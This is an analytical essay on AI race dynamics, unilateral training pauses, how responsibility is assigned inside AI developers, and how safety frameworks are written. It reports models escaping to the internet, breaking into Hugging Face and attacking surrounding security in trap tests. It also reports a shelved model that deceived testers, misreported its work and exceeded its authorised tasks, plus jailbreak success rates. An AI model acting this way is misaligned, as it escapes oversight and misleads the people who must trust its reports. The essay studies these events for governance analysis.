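*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how the closeness of a race affects safety. In the model, each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

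Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking the leader. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the lead to 0.2 raises that chance to 75%.

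Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The effect should be weaker where skill matters much more than cutting corners, since a typical lead is then larger.

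Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can also increase the danger. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. This result is about knowing who is ahead, so it isn't a general argument for secrecy. Knowing how careful a rival is has a different effect. Askell and colleagues expect companies that are open about their intentions and conduct to earn more trust, and so more cooperation.

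The percentages come from simple assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and its race ends when one team wins. It is most useful for what it shows about leads, which are short in AI. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year.

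Companies can try to reduce enmity directly. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI says it wants many developers to succeed, with no single winner.

### Mistakes without competition

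*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that would remain even if no developer wanted to beat the others. Suppose ten groups each honestly and independently judge whether it is safe to let a new model design its successor. It isn't, but each group has a 5% chance of concluding that it is, and any group can go ahead alone. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty groups, that chance rises to about 64%.

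The group that acts will usually be the one that most underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that a group hesitate to act alone when others with the same evidence and equally good intentions have decided not to. If the ten groups agreed to go ahead only when at least six of them approved, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about three in a million.

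That figure depends heavily on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI companies hire from one another and read the same research, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote gives much less protection against those. Deferring to others can also be a mistake, because the lone dissenter is sometimes right. Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to something safe, at least one would block it 40% of the time.

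### Doubts about the race

All of this matters less if AI development isn't much of a race. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be worth much, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Some business research finds that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues also doubt that the race has a finish line. Companies may keep trying to stay ahead of one another, which still rewards speed but gives them more chances to cooperate. The paper's analysis covers only cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

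In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected to the idea that racing must be rational for each competitor, because the winner may not survive if AI is as dangerous as many people in the race believe. In the payoff table, a developer gets 5 for racing alone and 4 if everyone holds back. If racing alone carries more than a 20% chance of losing everything, its expected payoff falls below 4. At 10% it is 4.5, and racing is still the better choice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Whether the table describes a real dilemma depends on how dangerous the companies think their own work is, and on whether they count other people's losses as well as their own.

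Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), worried about the effects of describing AI development as a race. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners and distrust its rivals, even if no one else is racing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own method. They treat companies as if they cared only about profit, in order to study a bad case, and warn that treating companies this way can help make the assumption true.

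US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the example's terms, he set p at zero for China. He may be right, but a Chinese official who heard him would have good reason to set p at zero for the United States.

Anthropic's founders instead chose to join the race in order to change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would make it more worthwhile for a developer to be careful on its own. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

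Zvi Mowshowitz answers in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's best practices are far too weak. He thinks it is especially bad since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Nobody can tell from theory whether Anthropic has slowed the race or sped it up, or observe the industry without Anthropic.

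### The companies that slowed down alone

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The reasoning behind such a proposal, as Fudan University summarises it, is that a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Yet by the end of the year both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down without any agreement.

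OpenAI acted first, saying on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company's reasons, given in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were its models' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards brought significant costs and research delays, and required an estimated 20% more computing for the model activity that the company now monitors. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in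 the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

OpenAI still released Astra in early September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that about a week later, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. No agreement was in place on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The model then contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and restarted on 1 October. It now trains them on a stored collection of web pages, without live internet access.

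Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. But it had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions in October, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The two companies took similar precautions after similar incidents, without a formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that the safety benefit of cutting data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company doing it alone. He pointed out that research teams might have to move into the data centres.

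In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to make its models follow their intended limits more reliably. It also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, small-scale research continues during the delay.

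OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. It proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but announced no matching delay. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to comparable standards, which corresponds to guessing at p in the example.

So a company can slow down alone, and claims that none can afford to are too strong. The cost is harder to judge, and OpenAI gave no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so investors' opinion of the delay is unclear. Amodei has said that an earlier decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several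 months.

These pauses are also weak evidence that companies will hold back for the sake of everyone else. OpenAI was repairing its security after its own models had escaped, and Anthropic was protecting its most valuable property. Either company might have done much the same without considering its rivals' conduct. Outsiders also cannot easily check what happened. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and that only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin. Anthropic had already told investors in an October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can be illegal, so the delay is unlikely to be invented, but the disclosure doesn't show whether the time was well spent.

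In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) separates what Anthropic can do alone, such as letting in outside evaluators, from limits on the pace of progress. He thinks those limits need the rest of the industry and government support, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Consistent with this, he would like the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, while Anthropic, acting alone, is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

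## How responsibility is divided inside a company

A company delays a model only when some person or committee inside it decides to. When it releases a dangerous one, many people could usually have objected, such as researchers, testers, security staff, lawyers and managers, but each may have assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It is the main practical argument against sharing a duty, because the more people share it, the less each may feel obliged to act.

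### Does sharing a duty weaken it?

John Darley and Bibb Latané ran the best-known test, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked about college life with others over an intercom. One of the others, actually a recorded voice, then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Of the 13 students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so they did care.

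These percentages describe individual students, but the victim needs only one person to report the emergency. Suppose the other listeners had been real, and each had decided independently at the rates Darley and Latané measured. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, with two listeners and 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, with five. The victim would be about as likely to get help with five hesitant listeners as with one who felt fully responsible.

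Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were present. Unlike Darley and Latané's students, people in a street can see one another react.

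Neither study is direct evidence of how a company behaves. The experiment was small, and the students in it were strangers facing an obvious emergency that lasted minutes. The cameras recorded real conflicts, but those were also easy for anybody to recognise as trouble. In a company, the warning may be one odd row in a table of test results, and raising it may delay a launch that the boss wants. However, a company can assign a particular employee in advance to watch for a particular danger, which nobody can do with passers-by.

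Sharing responsibility seems most harmful when several different tasks must all be done. If one alarm is enough, spreading the duty among five people does little harm. But a release may need five different checks, and missing one can let a dangerous model through. If five people each do their own check 85% of the time, all five checks get done in 44% of releases. If each does it 31% of the time, that falls to about 0.3%. These rates come from students who overheard a seizure, not from testers, so they only illustrate the difference.

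### Whom developers hold responsible

For *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 people who worked on AI in Australia. The interviewees accepted some responsibility but assigned much of it to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, to the users who decide what to do with the product, and to the systems themselves, which can develop in ways their makers don't control. They saw themselves as go-betweens with expertise but little power.

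David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they could do nothing about them. Because they build products out of modules that other people wrote, they can easily believe that harm is the responsibility of whoever made the previous part or will make the next.

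*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical paper with no new interviews, connects published interview studies like these with the work of Thompson and Nissenbaum on the problem of many hands. It argues that developers are central to the AI business but have little standing as moral agents. The studies also contain evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions. But they lack a strong community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace where they could act on their own judgement. An AI engineer may answer only to a manager, whereas a doctor answers to a professional regulator as well as a hospital.

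The samples are small, and people who agree to be interviewed about ethics may care about it more than their colleagues do. Neither interview study focused on frontier developers. Still, some of the excuses are probably accurate. An engineer who has no power to stop a release is not to blame for failing to stop it, so telling engineers to feel more responsible won't do much unless the company also gives some of them that power.

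### Putting names to decisions

A company can prevent much of this by settling in advance who does what, starting with a list of the decisions to be made. A frontier developer has at least four to make about each model: whether to train it, let its own staff use it, release it, and withdraw it. A company that reviews only releases will miss earlier dangers. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before customers had access to them.

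For each decision, the company names one person who decides, since each member of a committee of six can rely on the other five. It then names an adviser with a right to be heard, which means that the decision does not count until the decider has received the adviser's opinion in writing. The adviser should not work for the people whose bonuses depend on the launch. A separate body, with access to the same papers, can overrule the decider. In a small developer, the result might look like this:

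| Decision | Who decides | Who must be heard | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a large training run | Head of research | Safety adviser | Board committee |
| Let staff use the model | Head of security | Safety adviser | Board committee |
| Release the model | Chief executive | Safety adviser | Board committee |
| Withdraw the model | Engineer on duty | Chief executive, afterwards | Board committee |

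Finally, the company records dissent, with names and reasons, before anyone knows the outcome. After an accident, people tend to remember having had doubts. A written objection shows who raised them at the time, and it gives the board committee a reason to review a decision it might otherwise have overlooked.

Withdrawal needs different treatment because one person raising an alarm should be enough to trigger it. The company can let many people order a stop and debate the decision later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that speed helps only if the person who notices the problem is allowed to give the order.

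Naming a single decider can also create a scapegoat. Porter and colleagues describe a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident absorbs the blame for a much larger failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Someone with "safety" in their title but no power to move a launch date would be in that position. The decider therefore has to be senior enough to say no without losing their job.

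### A release decision, person by person

Suppose the developer in the table tests a new model, and in 4 of 200 tests it does things its instructions do not permit. The safety adviser recommends holding it back. The chief executive reads the advice but releases the model on schedule. The board committee receives the same papers and does nothing. Two weeks later, a customer asks the model to tidy up some files. The customer's administrator clicks "approve" on a long list of changes, and the model deletes the backups as well.

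Porter and colleagues divide the responsibilities attached to a role into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. The tester's task was to run the tests and report the results, and everyone involved had a moral duty not to conceal them. The legal duties, such as publishing a summary of the risks, belong to the company. The role would have been badly assigned if the tester had been told to "make sure the model is safe", because nobody could have judged whether the tester had done it. "Report by Friday how often the model exceeds its permissions in 200 tests" is clear, and the tester can do it with enough computers and time. It would still be a bad assignment if the same person also had to deliver the model on Friday whatever the results, because the two duties would conflict.

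The chief executive's decision and the administrator's click were both causes of the loss. The adviser's recommendation was not, since the release went ahead in spite of it. Porter and colleagues would classify the committee's failure to act as an omission, and people can be responsible for omissions just as they can for actions.

As for blame, the chief executive could have chosen otherwise, knew about the four failures, and owed customers reasonable care. Whether the release fell short of that care depends on the reasons for it, so the record matters. For example, engineers may have added a limit on deletions that they believed would work. The committee had the power to intervene and the information it needed, so it has to explain its silence. The tester and the adviser did their jobs. The administrator was careless, but approving hundreds of changes at once may have been an unreasonable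 task.

Now suppose nobody had assigned these roles, and the tester had mentioned the four failures on a call with twelve colleagues, each of whom assumed someone else would follow up. The customer would still lose the same backups, but an investigator would find twelve small omissions and no decision. With the roles in place, the investigator can check whether the adviser wrote to the chief executive.

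### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous models, describes an arrangement close to this one. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the test results and safeguards for each covered release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. OpenAI documents the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

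The advisory group is the weak part because it depends on the leadership it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, since OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". The decision rules do not provide for recording a single member's disagreement.

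The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override its safety advisory group. This would give the group a veto, which would restrain the chief executive, the person under the most commercial pressure. But the veto may not restrain much if the chief executive appoints the group's members, and a group able to block every decision could also delay an urgent shutdown. OpenAI could avoid that delay by requiring the group's agreement to go ahead with a project but not to stop one.

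The same leadership also controls the policy. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides on them, subject to the board. The policy binds the company less when its leaders can rewrite it just as it starts to apply. The 2025 version anticipated an update before any model reached "Critical", the policy's most dangerous level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which was the first model it had placed at that level for hacking, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

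OpenAI has since extended its reviews to decisions earlier in development. In November, it said a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to make that a rule.

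Legal duties have produced the clearest assignments of responsibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, makes one OpenAI company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with California's act. Another, OpenAI Ireland, is responsible for following the European Union's code of practice, overseen by its own board. For release decisions, though, the framework refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides.

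OpenAI's safety and security committee is meant to be the outside check on the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was one of its original members in 2024. That September, the company made it an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business.

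The people who do the work may not know who is in charge. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November over what he described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his allegation of an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of "safety and accountability". If he is right, clarifying who makes decisions would not fix the problem, because employees would still expect approval.

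### Who decides at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust is a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors, rising in stages to a majority. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The trust does not vote on individual models, so if it thought a release was reckless, it would have to work through the directors, who could instruct or replace the chief executive. That is a slow way to stop a product, but a chief executive who knows that the trust elects directors has a reason to listen to it.

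Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under those terms, the trust's independence depends partly on investors. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, these have included members of the public with no particular interest in the trust's purpose. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, so a handful of impatient funds could not abolish it on their own.

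Below the board, Anthropic's 2024 safety policy gave the final judgement on dangerous capabilities jointly to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", whose job was to see that the company followed the policy. Sharing responsibility between two named people is much better than sharing it among twenty, although each can still rely on the other. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that it weakened when it later rewrote the policy.

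Google spreads responsibility more widely. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous capability, the company draws up a response plan, and "appropriate" governance bodies approve it. The framework's examples of these bodies are two councils at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and one at Google itself. Several councils may catch more mistakes than one officer would. But an outsider cannot tell from this arrangement which council would have had to stop a particular release, and the councils' members might not always be sure either.

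### Has anyone said no?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

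Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Neither Ray nor Rai identifies who made the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, may have followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice or overruled it, or a manager further down may never have sent the model up for approval. Whether the episode shows that the arrangement works depends on which of these happened. If the advisers recommended release and Altman refused, for example, it would be good evidence about his judgement but no evidence about the advisers.

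OpenAI had something to lose by scrapping Astra 6.1, which is a reason to take the decision seriously. Its annual conference for software developers began the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the refusal applied only to that version. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI will keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it tries to correct the faults.

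OpenAI's board also found it hard to overrule a chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Although the dispute was not about a particular release, it showed that a formal power to say no has little effect if staff and investors side with the person being overruled. A committee that wants to stop a release needs to be able to show them its reasons, so a written record of the advice would also help with this.

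Jackson thinks that OpenAI probably made the right decision in September but, given the commercial pressure to release, should not have made it alone. A reader commented under the article that only the builder of a model is entitled to decide not to release it. The reader is right, since nobody proposes forcing OpenAI to sell a product it considers unsafe, but it doesn't follow that the builder alone should decide when to release a model. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, made unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models.

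## How ethical frameworks are written and by whom

AI companies wrote most of the standards they now use to judge whether to release a model or hold it back. People call these documents ethical frameworks, but they vary widely. Some are a page of ideals that engineers could not test a model against, while others specify which dangerous ability should stop a training run.

### Principles, rules of conduct and safety frameworks

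General principles describe what AI should be like. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a set in 2019 and updated it in 2024. Its topics include human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted another set in 2021, based on a draft by 24 experts. Governments negotiated both texts and would have to agree on any change, but neither is legally binding. Companies also write their own principles, which their managers can change whenever they like. Google issued a set in 2018, after employees protested against its work on image analysis for US military drones.

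Anthropic published the current rules of conduct for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. The main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. Anthropic uses the text in training, so most of it explains to the model why it should act in certain ways. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put human oversight ahead of its other ethical commitments and of being helpful. Anthropic consulted outsiders but alone decides what the text includes.

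OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approve the final version. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users cannot override the ban on helping to make a bomb, but they can ask the model to insult them because politeness is a default. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality for everyone, but ranking OpenAI's instructions above everyone else's is also a moral choice.

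In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models increasingly meet situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and disclosing side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach readers or models what to do in hard cases.

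Safety frameworks set out what a developer must do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Company leaders write and revise these policies. At OpenAI, safety advisers recommend changes and management decides. Under Anthropic's 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust that elects some of its directors.

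### One value, followed from aim to release

Almost every list of principles includes a promise to avoid harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework breaks that promise into steps, all of which the company applied to GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. The framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. One way for a model to reach Critical in hacking is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

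| Step | What the framework provides | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Treated large cyberattacks as the danger |
| Threshold | High and Critical levels of hacking ability | Placed Astra at Critical |
| Test | Automated tests, then deeper study by experts | Ran hacking benchmarks and set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system |
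| Safeguard | Protection during development as well as before release | Isolated and monitored the model, and trained it to refuse more requests |
| Decider | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September |
| Record | Publish the tests and the reasoning | Issued two advance notices and a safety overview on the day of release |

People had to use their judgement at each step, beginning with how much harm counts as severe. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the separate document OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, the definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition.

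People can also disagree about what makes a target "hardened" or a strategy "novel" under the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. On 7 August, before these checks were complete, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI chose to be cautious, which delayed its own product.

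The safeguards were harder to judge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests when tested against a set of tricks for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI should set a pass mark for each safeguard under the framework, but the announcement doesn't give one for refusals. If an attacker tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI has further defences, including software that detects and blocks misuse, so a real attacker's chances are lower. But the only general standard is that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

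OpenAI also set traps, in which a model given a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did so. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a less favourable finding on unauthorised attacks. Both results can be correct because the tests differed, but OpenAI had already based its release on its own result.

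Under the framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had paused. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had published a Critical standard, though it could answer that its new rules were that standard. The framework still gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, and on the day of release OpenAI told buyers in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

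### Do written principles change conduct?

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of guidelines for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73 of them and fairness or justice in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. Guidelines that used the same word often differed on what it meant and whom it applied to. The survey predates ChatGPT and every safety framework, but general lists of principles still often differ in this way.

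In the same year, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that these lists resembled the principles of medical ethics but lacked the conditions that make those principles work. Doctors share the aim of patient health and owe duties to their patients. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and regulators that can punish them. Mittelstadt thought AI developers had none of this, so agreement on a word such as "fairness" could hide disagreement about what to do.

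One experiment supports him. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical dilemmas from their field. They asked some participants to consider a professional code of ethics first, and found that it made no observable difference to the answers. The dilemmas were imaginary and nobody's job depended on the answers, so the result doesn't show how people behave in a company that enforces its code.

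Mittelstadt's argument is most dated on enforcement. Researchers can now also score companies against specific promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies had disclosed, so a firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero.

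After companies pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the best a score of 35% and the worst 8%. A framework that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Few companies had stated how much risk they would tolerate or what would make them stop development. The criteria are demanding, and some come from industries such as nuclear power that have decades of accident data, but companies can state when they would stop development without such data.

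### Companies that loosened their frameworks

In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework two months later. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under the new framework, it can release a model rated High if it considers the safeguards sufficient. The old rule also measured the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

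A more important new clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. In the example of developers A and B, A would be saying publicly that its restraint depends partly on B's. The clause describes the incentive candidly, but if every company had one, they could all weaken their safeguards in response to the least careful company, each staying slightly safer than the one it was copying.

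Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its 2026 framework, written for legal purposes, returns to the subject by including "harmful manipulation" as a risk, although the company calls its approach to it exploratory. A critique posted online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 text better organised than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because it generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

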